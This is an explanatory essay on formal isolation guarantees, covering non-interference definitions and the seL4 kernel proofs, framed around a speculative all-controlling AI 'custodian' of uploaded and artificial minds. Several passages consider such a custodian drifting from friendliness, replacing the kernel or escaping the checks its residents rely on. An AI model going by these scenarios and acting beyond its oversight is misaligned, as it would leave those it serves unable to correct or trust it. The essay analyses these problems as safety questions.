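# What formal isolation guarantees a powerful AI custodian of many minds could provide

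## Who would need protecting, and from whom?

Formal isolation is a part of computer security in which engineers prove mathematically that programs sharing a machine cannot observe or disturb each other except in ways that someone has allowed. They developed it for computers that hold several owners' secrets, and for machines such as aircraft, in which a fault in one program must not bring down another. The same methods are relevant to a more speculative case, in which many minds live on computers that are all run by one dominant AI system. Some of these minds are uploaded people (human minds copied into software) and others are artificial agents. What could the system prove to them about their safety from each other, from the outside world and from the system itself? Whether such minds would be conscious is an open question, but the guarantees don't depend on the answer, because a barrier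 between two programs works the same way whatever the programs are.

### The Sysop proposal

The idea of one AI system as the operating system of a whole society goes back to internet discussions of around 2000, where it was called the "Sysop". The word, short for "system operator", meant the person who ran an online discussion board, and Zittrain (1997), in *The Rise and Fall of Sysopdom*, already treated it as an anachronism. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute (today the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), revived it on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. Another member, who wrote as den Otter, expected any sufficiently advanced mind to treat all others as threats, and wanted a group of people to upload at the same moment. In *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed building an AI first, a "Sysop Mind" that would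 offer everyone the chance to upload and would stop the uploaded from harming each other. It would probably do this by letting uploaded minds reach external reality only through a "Sysop API". An API (application programming interface) is the fixed set of requests that one program accepts from another. A mind behind such an interface can request whatever it likes but has no other way to act on the world.

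Two days later, in *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky (2000) argued that if a thousand people fought one another to become superhuman, each would have a 0.1% chance of winning, while a trusted Sysop might, at a guess, have a 30% chance of working. When a correspondent asked about becoming the peacekeeper personally, Yudkowsky refused, saying "I can't see your source code", and seeing it would probably not have helped. Den Otter was equally suspicious of the Sysop, replying in another message that there were "absolutely no guarantees" because nobody can trust a system that keeps changing.

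*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) contains the fullest statement. It describes the Sysop as a superintelligence that would manage the Solar System's matter much as an operating system manages a computer, and calls it "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". Yudkowsky begins with Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which uploaded citizens live in "polises", computers a few metres across with trillions of inhabitants or more. He saw two ways for a world of independent polises to go wrong. If attack is easier than defence, an aggressor will eventually appear and take over the other polises. But if defence is easier, no one can rescue minds that a polis's rulers create and torture. A common operating system beneath all the polises would remove both dangers by refusing to carry out the abuse. People could do what they liked with the matter they controlled, but would get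 an "illegal operation" error if they tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house. To prevent people from copying themselves into poverty, Yudkowsky also suggested that anyone who created a new citizen might have to give that citizen a minimum amount of computing power to live on.

Critics on the list objected to the Sysop's own power. Gordon Worley (2001), in *Sysop vs. Liberty*, opposed any outside veto over the use of one's own computers, and described the choice as one between living free at the risk of destruction and living safely in a cage. Jim Fehlinger (2001), in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, argued that the Sysop would have to keep improving itself, perhaps for ever, to stay in control as its clients grew, and that it might eventually change in a way nobody had foreseen. He asked whether the clients could then leave it behind, singly or all together. Yudkowsky replied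 that the Sysop was a prediction of what a friendly superintelligence would decide to do, not a fixed program, and that such a superintelligence would drop the arrangement and let people go if the arrangement stopped serving them. This doesn't answer Fehlinger's question, which was about a Sysop that had not stayed friendly.

Worley also proposed an alternative, the "Unix Scenario", in which an unconscious process underlies society and only enforces rules. In *Re: The Politics of Dancing*, Yudkowsky (2001) agreed that people would find this less frightening, but thought it less plausible and not necessarily safer. Yudkowsky argued that the motives of a superintelligence with no wish to interfere could be "just as solid a safeguard" as physical impossibility. The same morning, tired of readers picturing the Sysop as a tribal chief, Yudkowsky declared the Sysop Scenario "junked" because it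 could not get a fair hearing, not because the reasoning had failed.

The comparison with physical law leaves out the question of evidence. People can test a physical law, but they have no obvious way to examine the motives of a mind far cleverer than they are. Yudkowsky had rejected the volunteer peacekeeper for much the same reason. A proof about a mechanism would be a different kind of evidence, one that people could check without first settling what the superintelligence wants.

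Damien Broderick, a science-fiction writer on the same list, had suggested the name "Custodian" for such a system, and Yudkowsky disliked its overtones of human authority. Here the word means the dominant AI system that controls the machines, without those overtones. A resident is a mind, uploaded or artificial, that runs on them.

### Digital people

Later writers kept the residents and mostly dropped the benevolent superintelligence. In *Digital People FAQ*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagines tens of thousands of uploaded people on a server that a private company owns. The law treats them as persons. Each starts with a prepaid contract that assures their existence until, say, a hundred years after the birth of the biological original. The owner must tell them what they are and how to reach people who matter to them, may not significantly change their surroundings without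 their consent, and must stop running anyone who asks to stop. These are all legal duties, and the owner keeps the technical power to break them. Karnofsky's dystopian variant changes only the law, so that whoever owns the server can run whatever they want on it. A companion essay, *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, notes that whoever controlled a digital person's environment could have "almost unlimited control" over that person.

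Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, stress that someone could create, imprison, copy, manipulate or murder a mind within a single computer without anyone outside seeing it. Software piracy could amount to kidnapping. They also argue that digital minds would change the economics of conquest. An army that massacres a human population loses what that population produced, but an attacker who hacks or replaces a population of digital minds and leaves the hardware intact gains its production. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society must be able to look inside any computer, including private computers, that could house minds. To limit the loss of privacy, they suggest a digital inspector that reports whether a crime is going on and then discards its memory of the visit.

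How bad the setting looks depends a good deal on how secure computers can be. Eckersley and Sandberg's (2014) advice on brain emulation, the simulation of a brain in software, depends on the same question. They argued that open development makes the technology safer if computers can be kept secure, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is "deep and unavoidable". They tentatively leaned towards thinking that computers can be secured. *Secure homes for digital people*, by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, assumes that an adversary already has a digital person's code and asks what that person could still keep. Its answer is a cryptographic "home" that is private and tamper-proof but needs a very large amount of computation.

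### What a resident might want

These writings differ in their politics, but the protections they describe overlap enough to make a short list:

- Nobody reads the resident's memory, thoughts or private conversations without permission. Security engineers call this confidentiality.
- Nobody alters the resident's mind or immediate surroundings without permission. This is integrity.
- The resident goes on running, with enough memory and processor time to live on. This is availability.
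- Nobody makes a second copy of the resident without permission.
- Nobody rewinds the resident, that is, restores the mind to an earlier saved state and runs it again.

Availability is a matter of degree. A Gizmodo article on Anders Sandberg's view of the ethics of emulation raised the question of whether an emulated person has a right to live in real time. If the custodian runs a resident at a hundredth of normal speed, the resident is still running but can no longer hold a conversation with anyone outside.

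Copying and rewinding are listed separately because the standard trio does not cover them. A thief who duplicates a sealed program and runs the duplicate has not read or altered anything, and the original keeps running undisturbed. With rewinding, every step the resident lives through may be legitimate, but it is wrong to make the resident repeat those steps with no memory of having done so. Christiano mentions that, as a result, a rewound person might not know what they have already told the outside world.

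Keeping programs isolated does not satisfy some of the wishes in these texts. Karnofsky's right to stop existing, the right to know one's own situation, and Fehlinger's right to leave all require the custodian to do something.

### Kernels, policies and proofs

Keeping programs apart on a computer begins with the kernel, the small program that controls the hardware directly. On a phone, the kernel lets a game use the processor for a few thousandths of a second, then switches it to the banking app. It also sets up the hardware so that the game cannot read the banking app's memory.

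A partition is the share of memory, processor time and devices that belongs to one resident. It is like a flat in an apartment block, which has its own rooms, meter and front door but shares pipes and walls with the neighbours.

The kernel also needs a policy that lists which partitions may send information to which others. Each permission applies in one direction only. In a hospital, the laboratory may send test results to the ward, and the ward may send charges to the accounts office, but no information about patients' debts should go back to the laboratory.

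A machine-checked proof is written in steps so small that a simple program can confirm that each one follows from those before it. Similarly, a chess website can reject illegal moves without being able to play well. Even if the custodian that wrote the proof were a superintelligence, the residents would not have to follow its reasoning or approve of its motives, as long as they could rely on the checker.

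They would also have to rely on the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. A patient taking a prescribed medicine depends in this way on the doctor, the manufacturer and the pharmacist who labels it, and a mistake by any of them can do harm. The pharmacy's till is outside the base because it can break without endangering the patient. Engineers try to keep the base small because they must either prove each part correct or take it on trust.

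A formal guarantee is a theorem that if the assumptions A hold, then every possible run of the model M has the property P. The model is a mathematical description of the machine, which sets out the states it can be in and how it moves from one to the next. Testing covers the attacks that the testers thought of. Because the theorem applies to every run, it also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, including any that a resident much more intelligent than the designers might invent.

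Even if its proof is sound, a guarantee about a computer can fail to protect the residents when the real machine does something that M leaves out or when one of the assumptions in A is false. Christiano acknowledges that the cryptographic home would fail if a security assumption proved mistaken, if future computers grew large enough to break the codes, or if someone implemented the scheme badly. P may also be the wrong property. For example, a theorem that no partition can read another's memory does not guarantee a resident enough processor time.

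### The custodian, outsiders and other residents

Which assumptions are safe depends on who the attacker is, and the custodian is the hardest case. Unix, a family of operating systems, has a smaller version of the same problem. Every file and running program on a Unix machine has an owner, and other users need the owner's permission to touch it (Seebass, Snyder and colleagues, *UNIX System Administration Handbook, Third Edition*, 2000). The administrator's account, "root", is exempt from many of these checks. According to Florida State University's *Root and Administrator Tasks*, a program that runs as root can open any local file and raise limits on resources that other users can only lower. Users may therefore have no protection from root even when they are very well protected from each other. A custodian has at least as much power as root, since it may be able to replace the kernel, and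 a theorem about a kernel covers only machines that are still running it. Protection from the custodian needs either a proof that also covers the custodian's own conduct or a technique, such as Christiano's home, that works on hardware an attacker controls.

Outsiders are people or systems with no partition of their own. Some of them arrive over the network, where the kernel and the programs that handle incoming messages can stop them. Others may get physical access to the machine. The kernel can't stop someone who carries off the storage, because that person never makes a request to it, so encryption and building security have to protect the data. An honest custodian is the residents' ally against outsiders, and they may well want it to be powerful.

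A theorem about the kernel is best suited to guarding against other residents. A resident who wants to spy on a neighbour can act only by running instructions inside a partition, and the model can include every such instruction and the kernel's response to it. If the model is accurate, being more intelligent does not help the attacker.

Isolation protects only those whom the policy lists. In Yudkowsky's torturing polis, it works perfectly but protects the torturer. If a resident creates a mind inside its own partition, the kernel treats that mind as part of the resident's memory, so the isolation that stops neighbours from interfering also stops anyone from helping. Yudkowsky wanted any conscious being in a simulation to count as a citizen from the instant it became conscious, free to refuse its creator. On the custodian's machines, someone would have to detect each new mind before it could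 be given its own partition. Bostrom and Shulman see the same difficulty in an AI that creates and mistreats minds within its own thoughts, and they accept that preventing this may require monitoring private thought. A policy that gave every resident complete privacy would rule out that monitoring.

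## What does non-interference mean exactly?

A policy that forbids one resident, Ada, from sending information to her neighbour Ben needs a definition of sending. Before 1982 most models of computer security relied on rules about access, such as which users may open which files. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) points out two weaknesses of such rules. They describe a mechanism, so they give no guidance where the mechanism falls short, and it is easy to build a system that follows them exactly but is obviously insecure. Non-interference instead specifies the result. Whatever Ada does, Ben should see exactly what he would have seen if she had done nothing.

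### Deleting one party's actions

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) made this idea exact. It describes a computer as a state machine with a set of possible states, a starting state, a rule for how each command changes the state, and a rule for what each user sees in each state. The users can be people or programs. Ada interferes with Ben if, for some sequence of commands, deleting all of hers and running the rest from the same starting state would change what Ben sees at the end.

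In slightly simplified notation, a group of users G does not interfere with a group G′ if, for every history w and every user u in G′,

out(run(w), u) = out(run(purge(w, G)), u)

- w is a history, a list of entries such as (Ada, take), in the order in which the users gave the commands.
- run(w) is the state that the machine reaches from its starting state by carrying out w.
- purge(w, G) is the same list without the entries of anyone in G.
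- out(s, u) is everything that user u sees when the machine is in state s.

G can have many members, so "for every history" includes histories in which several residents conspire. A policy is a set of such assertions. Goguen and Meseguer also allowed purging by command, so a policy can let Ada and Ben exchange messages through one approved channel and forbid every other influence between them.

The definition covers only the information that the function out includes. Goguen and Meseguer assumed that out contains everything the system tells its users, and they left aside whatever users learn in other ways. If Ben can time his neighbour's work but the model has no clock, the equation can hold even though he learns a good deal. Goguen and Meseguer described security work as four tasks, of which only the last is purely mathematical: finding out what a community needs, writing that down as a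 formal requirement, modelling the system, and proving that the model meets the requirement.

Suppose Ada and Ben share a pool of 10 memory blocks. Each can take a block or give one back, and Ben can query how many he could still take. The state is the pair (a, b), where a is the number of blocks Ada holds and b is the number Ben holds, so Ben's query returns 10 − a − b. Let the history w be the single entry (Ada, take). The machine goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and Ben's query returns 9. Purging Ada's entry leaves an empty history, so the machine stays at (0, 0) and the query returns 10. Because the results differ, Ada interferes with Ben, although she has never touched his memory. The definition only determines whether she interferes, not how much information she could send him this way.

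If each of them now has a fixed quota of 5 blocks, Ben's query returns 5 − b, which is 5 whether or not Ada takes a block. However, Ada cannot use Ben's blocks when he leaves them idle.

### Checking single steps

One history on which the two numbers agree proves very little, because there are infinitely many others. Goguen and Meseguer therefore developed a method called unwinding, which replaces the claim about whole histories with checks on single steps. In Rushby's version, the person writing the proof first chooses, for each observer, a relation that says when two states look the same to that observer. For the machine with quotas, let two states look the same to Ben if he holds the same number of blocks in both. Three conditions then have to hold:

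1. Output consistency: if two states look the same to Ben, he gets the same output in both. His query returns 5 − b, which depends only on b, so this holds.
2. Local respect: an action by someone who may not interfere with Ben leaves the state looking the same to him. Ada's commands change a and never b, so this holds too.
3. Step consistency: if two states look the same to Ben, they still look the same after the same action in both. When Ben takes a block, b rises by one in both states, or stays at 5 in both if he has reached his quota. Ada's commands leave b alone in both.

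To see why these checks are enough, imagine two copies of the machine, one running the full history and the other the purged one. They start in the same state. When the next entry is Ben's, both copies carry it out, and step consistency keeps them looking the same to him. When it is Ada's, only the copy with the full history carries it out, and local respect keeps the two looking the same to Ben. At the end, output consistency ensures that Ben gets the same number from both. The machine with quotas has only 36 states, so a person could check every step by hand, and those checks would cover histories of any length.

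The shared pool fails the checks. If "looks the same to Ben" again means that he holds the same number of blocks, output consistency fails, because (0, 0) and (1, 0) look the same but give 10 and 9. If the relation also requires the same number of free blocks, output consistency holds but local respect fails, because Ada changes that number whenever she takes a block. No other relation can pass all the checks, because the theorem would then prove the pool secure, and we have just seen it leak. Rushby also proved the converse for this plain form of the definition, that every secure system has some relation that passes.

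Eggert, van der Meyden and colleagues noted in *The Complexity of Intransitive Noninterference* (2011) that finding the relation for a real system takes a lot of human ingenuity. They showed that for a system with finitely many states, a program can decide without that help whether non-interference holds, in a time that grows only moderately (polynomially) with the number of states. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2 to the power of 8,192 possible states, so for large systems a person or an AI still has to find the relation.

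### Why one run is never enough

Suppose Ada takes a block from the shared pool and Ben's query then returns 9. This is interference. The same commands would give the same answer without interference on a machine that permanently reserves 9 blocks for Ben and 1 for Ada. The record of what happened is identical in both cases, which differ only in what Ben would have seen in a run that never took place, where Ada did nothing.

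*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) builds a general theory around this observation. Many requirements are properties of single runs. One of the paper's examples forbids a system to write to the network after reading from a file, and a log of one run is enough to prove a violation. Non-interference is a property of the whole set of runs that a system could produce, because whether one run is acceptable depends on whether another is also possible. Clarkson and Schneider call such properties hyperproperties. Catching a breach takes at least two runs, so Ben can't catch one from his diary alone, however carefully he keeps it, because it describes a single run. Proving that there is no breach takes an argument about all possible runs.

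Engineers can still use ordinary proof methods by combining two copies of the program, with separate variables, into one larger program. If the copies start with the same public values and different secrets, their public values must still agree at the end. This is a property of single runs of the larger program. Others had used this method for pairs of runs, and Clarkson and Schneider extended it to properties whose violations can be shown with any fixed number of runs. Micinski, Rabe, Sánchez and their co-authors (2014) later designed logics in which one formula can refer to several runs at once, and built a prototype that checks some of these formulas automatically.

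### Secure descriptions with insecure programs

Proofs about large programs usually start from a short description of what the program may do. Engineers prove the property they want for the description, then prove refinement, meaning that the program does only what the description allows. This is safe for properties of single runs, because if no permitted run is bad, a program that produces only permitted runs can't produce a bad one.

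A system's description can satisfy non-interference even if a program that follows it does not. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, and leave open how it chooses. Either output is possible whatever the secret is, so an observer cannot tell the secret from the output. But a program that always outputs the secret bit also fits this description, and it reveals the secret. The same can happen with the memory blocks. Suppose the description lets the kernel give Ben his five blocks in any order. A program could follow it by starting with an odd-numbered block when Ada has taken something and an even-numbered one otherwise. Ben can then tell whether Ada has taken something from the first block he receives.

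Refinement removes runs, so it can break definitions that require certain runs to be possible. Generalized non-interference, a version for nondeterministic systems, requires that for any two runs, there is a third with the secret inputs of the first and the public events of the second. Refinement can remove that third run. Clarkson and Schneider showed that refinement preserves exactly those hyperproperties that still hold after any runs are removed. One of these is observational determinism, which requires the system to look deterministic to the person it keeps secrets from.

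Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2012), in *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels*, took this route when preparing the proof for seL4, a small working kernel. Their definition forbids any open choice whose result a partition could see. Refinement therefore preserves the property, so they could prove it for the description and carry it down to the program. In their experience, reasoning about the description took roughly a tenth of the effort of reasoning about the program directly. The drawback is that every visible choice in the description must be settled first, including those its writers had left open for convenience.

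### Policies with a go-between

An older kind of policy ranks information by security class. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) arranges these classes in a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have a lowest class at or above both, so a report that draws on sources from two classes can go there. Information may move only to the same class or a higher one. A program can break this rule without copying the information. In an example from University of Oregon lecture slides, a program moves top-secret information down by setting a secret value to 1 if a top-secret number is zero, and to 0 otherwise.

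Such rankings are transitive, meaning that if information may flow from A to B and from B to C, it may also flow from A to C. Rushby proved the converse, that every transitive policy is a ranking of this kind, and credited Denning with a similar result.

The plain definition doesn't fit the hospital policy from the previous section, which lets the laboratory affect the accounts office only through the ward. To apply the definition, we delete everything the laboratory did. The ward then has no test to charge for, so the accounts office gets no bill. The hospital therefore fails the definition even though it works as intended.

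Haigh and Young found the first satisfactory repair in the 1980s, and Rushby put it into its standard form. Their version deletes an action only if no later chain of permitted steps could have carried its effect to the observer. Suppose the laboratory reports a result, the ward sends a bill, and the laboratory reports another result. Purging this history for the accounts office removes the second report but keeps the first, because the ward acted after it and could have passed on its effect. Unwinding also changes slightly, since what the accounts office sees after an action may now depend on both what it saw before and what the acting party could see. Rushby argued that Haigh and Young's unwinding theorem was wrong and, because earlier attempts had failed, had a computer check his replacement.

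These policies control the route that information takes. Rushby's main example is an encryption device in which messages may pass from the secret side to the public side only through the encryption unit or a bypass for addresses. He remarked that specifying what those components must do is a separate problem. The hospital's policy still holds if the ward copies a patient's full diagnosis onto the bill, so somebody has to trust the ward or prove something further about it.

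*On Notions of Causality and Distributed Knowledge* (van der Meyden, 2008) argues that the repaired definition is still too permissive. To adapt its example to residents, suppose information may flow only from Ada and Ben to their own secretaries, and from both secretaries to a third resident, Cleo. Ada acts, then Ben acts, and then both secretaries report. The repaired purge keeps all four actions in their original order, so a system that tells Cleo that Ada acted before Ben counts as secure. But each secretary sees only one resident's actions, so they could not work out the order even if they pooled their records.

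Van der Meyden's alternative, TA-security, calculates the most that each party could know if everyone passed on all they were permitted to know, and requires that nobody's observations reveal more. A stricter version, TO-security, lets parties pass on only what they have observed, which rules out, for example, forwarding an email attachment unopened. Eggert and colleagues proved that no program can decide TO-security for every finite system, while TA-security can be decided in polynomial time. *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (2016) reports that several large projects have verified policies with go-betweens for kernels built to keep partitions separate. A resident relying on such a result would need to know which definition the engineers used.

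### Protecting what was there at the start

Purging protects what residents do, but an uploaded person's memories are already in the machine's state before anyone gives a command. According to Purdue University's lecture slides *Noninterference and Nondeducibility*, the 1982 definition implicitly assumes that the starting state contains nothing sensitive. A machine that showed Ben a copy of Ada's original memories from the beginning would pass the test, since deleting her commands would not change what he saw.

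Von Oheimb (2004), in *Information Flow Control Revisited*, introduced nonleakage to cover this case. It involves no purging. Instead it compares the same history w from two starting states, s and t. Suppose s and t look the same to Ben and to everyone whose information may reach him during w. They may still differ in anything else, such as Ada's memories. Nonleakage then requires that

out(run(w, s), Ben) = out(run(w, t), Ben)

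where run(w, s) is the state that the machine reaches from s. Ben may find out that Ada has been active, but not what her partition contained. Von Oheimb called the combination of nonleakage and non-interference noninfluence.

He applied a form of nonleakage to a model of the Infineon SLE66, a smart-card processor that holds a secret key. The proof revealed a leak the designers already knew about and allowed. The chip could reveal either one encrypted value or the key itself, but it then locked completely, so an attacker could never get both. An attacker could also learn which of the chip's secret functions were available. Apart from these exceptions, and assuming the chip's functions did not themselves leak, no secret information got out, even in part.

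Nonleakage suits a machine on which residents take turns by a fixed timetable. If everyone knows that Ada runs from noon until one, deleting her turns from the history makes less sense, as Murray and colleagues observed. Whether a system satisfies nonleakage can depend on what the model counts as an action. If "Ada takes a block" is an action, the shared pool passes, because she takes the block in both runs and Ben's query gives the same number. If the model lists only "Ada's turn" and what she does with it depends on her memory, the pool fails, because Ben sees 9 when her memories lead her to take a block and 10 when they don't. The model needs to work in this second way for residents whose choices depend on what they remember.

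### Rival definitions

David Sutherland proposed a different test, nondeducibility, in 1986. As van der Meyden and Zhang define it in *A Comparison of Semantic Models for Noninterference* (2008), every sequence of actions Ada could take must be compatible with everything Ben could observe, so he can never rule out any of those sequences.

An example in the Purdue slides shows how nondeducibility differs from non-interference. Ada writes a message, and Cleo supplies random bits as a key. The system sends Ben each message bit unchanged if the key bit is 0, and flipped if it is 1. Neither Ada nor Cleo may interfere with Ben. The system violates non-interference, because deleting their inputs changes what Ben receives. It still satisfies nondeducibility, because any message could have produced what he received, given a suitable key. Nondeducibility seems the more sensible test here, since a truly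 random key hides the message completely.

Now suppose Cleo's key bits are 0 in 99% of cases. About 99% of the message's bits then reach Ben unchanged, so he can read it. Nondeducibility still holds because every message remains possible, however unlikely, and this is a serious defect in the definition for a resident who wants privacy.

In 1990, Wittbold and Johnson described a system that passes Sutherland's test but still lets Ada, the secret party, directly control what Ben observes by choosing each action based on what she has seen so far. To rule this out, they required that Ben's possible observations be the same whatever strategy Ada follows. Van der Meyden and Zhang showed that this requirement adds nothing in systems where parties act one at a time without a shared clock, so it matters only for synchronous machines.

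McLean (1990), in *Security Models and Information Flow*, objected that nondeducibility describes the sharing of information rather than its flow. It is symmetrical, so if Ben can deduce nothing about Ada, she can deduce nothing about him, and this rules out policies that let information pass one way. McLean's Flow Model brings in time and probability. Let Lₜ be the values that Ben can see at time t, and let H and L be the complete earlier histories of the secret values and of the values he can see. A system is secure only if

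p(Lₜ | H & L) = p(Lₜ | L)

This means that someone who knows the public history could not predict what Ben sees next any better by also knowing the secret history. If we treat Ada's message as the secret and the key as randomness inside the machine, a fair key passes this test and the 99% key fails it.

McLean was not satisfied with the formula either, because a statistical connection need not be a leak. For example, a system might record every public entry in a secret audit file before the entry appears in public. The secret file would then predict the public entries without having influenced them. McLean thought the Flow Model might handle this case, since the earlier public history may already contain the same information, but left open whether it could handle more elaborate ones.

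The 1982 definition of non-interference protects secret inputs but not secrets computed from public inputs. McLean illustrated this gap with a machine that turns public numbers into secret cryptographic keys. Because the machine has no secret inputs, a public channel could repeat every key without violating the definition. A resident's new thoughts are in a similar position when they arise from public events and old memories rather than from private messages. Nonleakage protects those thoughts only to the extent that they depend on the memories.

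McLean's separability, a much stricter definition, would avoid many of these difficulties. *Expressing Security Properties Using Selective Interleaving Functions* describes it as treating the system as two independent subsystems, so that anything one party does is compatible with anything the other does. Separability is secure by any reasonable standard but, according to the paper, unrealistic to expect in practice. It would also prevent residents from exchanging even one message.

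### Integrity and availability

"Ada does not interfere with Ben" means that deleting her commands never changes what he sees. This gives Ada confidentiality, because her affairs stay private from him, and gives Ben integrity, because she cannot alter his files or surroundings in any way he could notice. Goguen and Meseguer give the example of a file and the commands that create, change or delete it. If those commands do not interfere with a user, nobody can use them to change what that user reads. For Ada and Ben each to have both protections, Ben must also not interfere with Ada. Goguen and Meseguer call a group of users isolated when the group and the other users do not interfere with each other.

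Nonleakage protects confidentiality but not integrity. If Ada had a command that wiped Ben's memory, it would leave the same blank in both of the runs that nonleakage compares, so the definition would still be satisfied. Murray and colleagues therefore have separate unwinding conditions for confidentiality and integrity. The confidentiality condition is enough for nonleakage, but noninfluence needs both. Anyone offered a proof of nonleakage should therefore ask for a separate proof of integrity.

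Neither definition guarantees availability. In the machine with quotas, Ada cannot reduce Ben's 5 blocks, so no neighbour can starve him. But quotas of 0 blocks also satisfy the equation, as does a kernel that freezes both residents forever, since Ben's view is then the same with or without Ada's commands. Murray and colleagues' definition does not guarantee that every request to the kernel finishes; they assume that someone has already proved this.

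Clarkson and Schneider use separate policies for availability. Guaranteed service, under which every request eventually gets a response, is a property of single runs. A limit on the average response time over all possible runs is a hyperproperty, because whether a delay is acceptable in one run depends on the delays in the others. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a custodian that answered each of Ben's requests after a century would still be providing guaranteed service. To be useful to him, the guarantee would have to include a rate.

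## What has been proved about a working kernel?

The machine with quotas has only 36 states, so a person can check it by hand. A kernel that could run residents has thousands of lines of code. Researchers worked on provably secure operating systems for more than thirty years before anyone proved non-interference for the code of a general-purpose kernel.

### From PSOS to separation kernels

The first serious attempts to verify a kernel were two projects of the late 1970s, PSOS (Provably Secure Operating System) and UCLA Secure Unix. According to *seL4* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013), these projects and their successors in the 1980s aimed mainly to prove functional correctness, which is that a program does what its description requires. Proving that the code also kept secrets was not yet feasible.

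John Rushby proposed a more modest design in 1981, the separation kernel. It only has to make one computer behave like several separate computers joined by a few wires. It needs no information about what is secret or why, so it can be small.

Companies later sold separation kernels for aircraft and other critical machines. Some came with proofs, but the proofs were about hand-written models. For one of these kernels, INTEGRITY-178B, a computer checked the proof about the model, but only careful informal argument connected the model to the program. A mistake in the program could therefore invalidate the result without anyone noticing. Even the strictest levels of Common Criteria, a scheme for evaluating the security of computer products, did not require proofs about the code itself, because most people thought them infeasible.

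### How seL4 keeps partitions apart

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it contains only what has to run with full control of the hardware. File storage, networking and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. Heiser (2020), in *The seL4 Microkernel*, puts the Linux kernel at about 20 million lines of code and seL4 at about ten thousand.

A program on seL4 can act on an object, such as a page of memory or another program, only if it holds a capability for that object. A capability is a token that names one object and lists what its holder may do with it. The kernel stores all the tokens itself, so programs cannot forge them.

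When the machine starts, an initial program holds every capability. It creates the partitions, shares out the capabilities and then destroys itself. The 2013 proof covers the machine only after that, so it does not establish what happens if a custodian stays in charge.

Inside a partition, a resident can create and delete programs, pass messages between them and run a complete copy of Linux. Partitions can communicate only through shared memory and simple notifications. For example, if Ben has permission to read one of Ada's pages and Ada has permission to send him notifications, information can flow from Ada to Ben but not back.

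### The attacker and the theorem

Murray and colleagues assume that, once the partitions exist, all the programs in them are malicious and cooperate with each other. The attackers know the kernel's code and the whole configuration, can run any instructions and try any request to the kernel, and want to read or infer the contents of a partition that the policy keeps secret from them. Murray and colleagues also assume that the machine has a single processor and trustworthy hardware, and that nobody can get at it physically, though it may be connected to hostile networks. They do not consider leaks through timing.

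The policy follows from the capabilities. Ada may send information to Ben if her capabilities let her change anything he can read, or anything the kernel reads for him and reveals in its replies. The scheduler, the part of the kernel that decides whose turn it is, may influence everyone, because a partition can always tell that it is running. Nobody may influence the scheduler, because it might then pass information from any resident to all the others.

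The property is a form of nonleakage. Take any number of steps n and any two states s and t that the machine can reach. Then

if s ~ t for the scheduler and for everyone in sources(n, s, Ben), then sₙ ~ tₙ for Ben

- s ~ t for Ben means that everything Ben can read is the same in both states. For the scheduler, it means that the scheduler's own records are the same.
- sources(n, s, Ben) is the set of partitions whose information the policy allows to reach Ben within n steps from s, directly or through go-betweens. It always includes Ben.
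- sₙ and tₙ are any states that the machine can be in n steps after s and t.

If Ada is not among Ben's sources, replacing her memories with completely different ones does not change Ben's partition at all, however long the machine runs.

Von Oheimb's version compared two runs of the same list of commands. This version compares runs with the same number of steps, and what a resident does in a step depends on the contents of its partition. The shared pool of memory blocks would therefore correctly fail this version's test.

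A step covers everything a partition does between one timer tick and the next. Murray and colleagues first modelled smaller steps, but these made harmless events look like leaks. During a long request, the kernel pauses now and then to check for interrupts (signals from devices that need attention), and the number of pauses depends on the data in the request. No other partition can see any of this until its own turn, so the team merged the small steps into one.

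The full theorem is that the C code of seL4 has this property if the machine's starting state s₀ meets four conditions:

1. The kernel's own records are in order.
2. The capabilities that the partitions hold match the policy, and the policy contains no permission through which a partition could gain more power later.
3. All interrupts except the timer's are switched off.
4. There is a spare copy of every capability that reaches across a partition boundary, in a place that no partition can touch.

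### Three layers of proof

The proof has three layers, each of which uses the ones before it. All three are written in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing proofs that has a small core to check every step.

The team first proved functional correctness, using a refinement proof that links the C code to a shorter description of the kernel. The proof took about 25 person-years, much of it spent on invariants, which are facts about the kernel's records that hold at all times. The later layers also rely on these invariants. Isabelle users write "sorry" in place of a step they have not yet proved, and the team removed the last "sorry" on 29 July 2009. The seL4 Foundation, which looks after the kernel, celebrates the date every year, according to its *seL4 News*.

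In 2011, Sewell and colleagues proved integrity, which means that a running program can change only what its capabilities permit. They also proved that, under a suitable policy, no program ever gains more authority than the policy grants. The work took about 10 person-months.

Murray and colleagues then proved confidentiality by unwinding, which means checking one step at a time. They had to show that what Ben can read after a step depends only on what he could read before it, on the scheduler and, if the policy lets the running partition send to him, on that partition's contents.

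When the running partition is not allowed to send to Ben, the proof that he cannot learn anything from the step rests almost entirely on the integrity theorem, which guarantees that nothing he can read changes during it.

Most of the effort went into steps where information is allowed to flow, because the kernel must not leak anything else at the same time. When Ada sends Ben a notification, the kernel has to check whether he is waiting for it. If the result of her request depended on this, she would learn something about Ben through a channel meant only for sending to him. Murray and colleagues had to consider every possible state of the notification object and show that Ada sees the same result in each. They describe these proofs as among the hardest of the project. They also had to show that when the kernel switches partitions, no information from the previous one remains in the processor's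 registers (its small internal stores) or in a page of memory that all programs share.

All of this reasoning was about the 4,970-line description. Refinement then extended the result to the 8,830 lines of C. This step is safe only because the property, as in the same group's 2012 definition, forbids the description from leaving open any choice whose outcome a partition could see.

The confidentiality project lasted 21 months and took about 51 person-months of work. About 2 of those went into a new scheduler, 23 into removing open choices from the description, and 26 into the security proofs, which have 27,756 lines. Murray and colleagues estimate that proving the same property directly about the C code would have taken more than 25 additional person-years.

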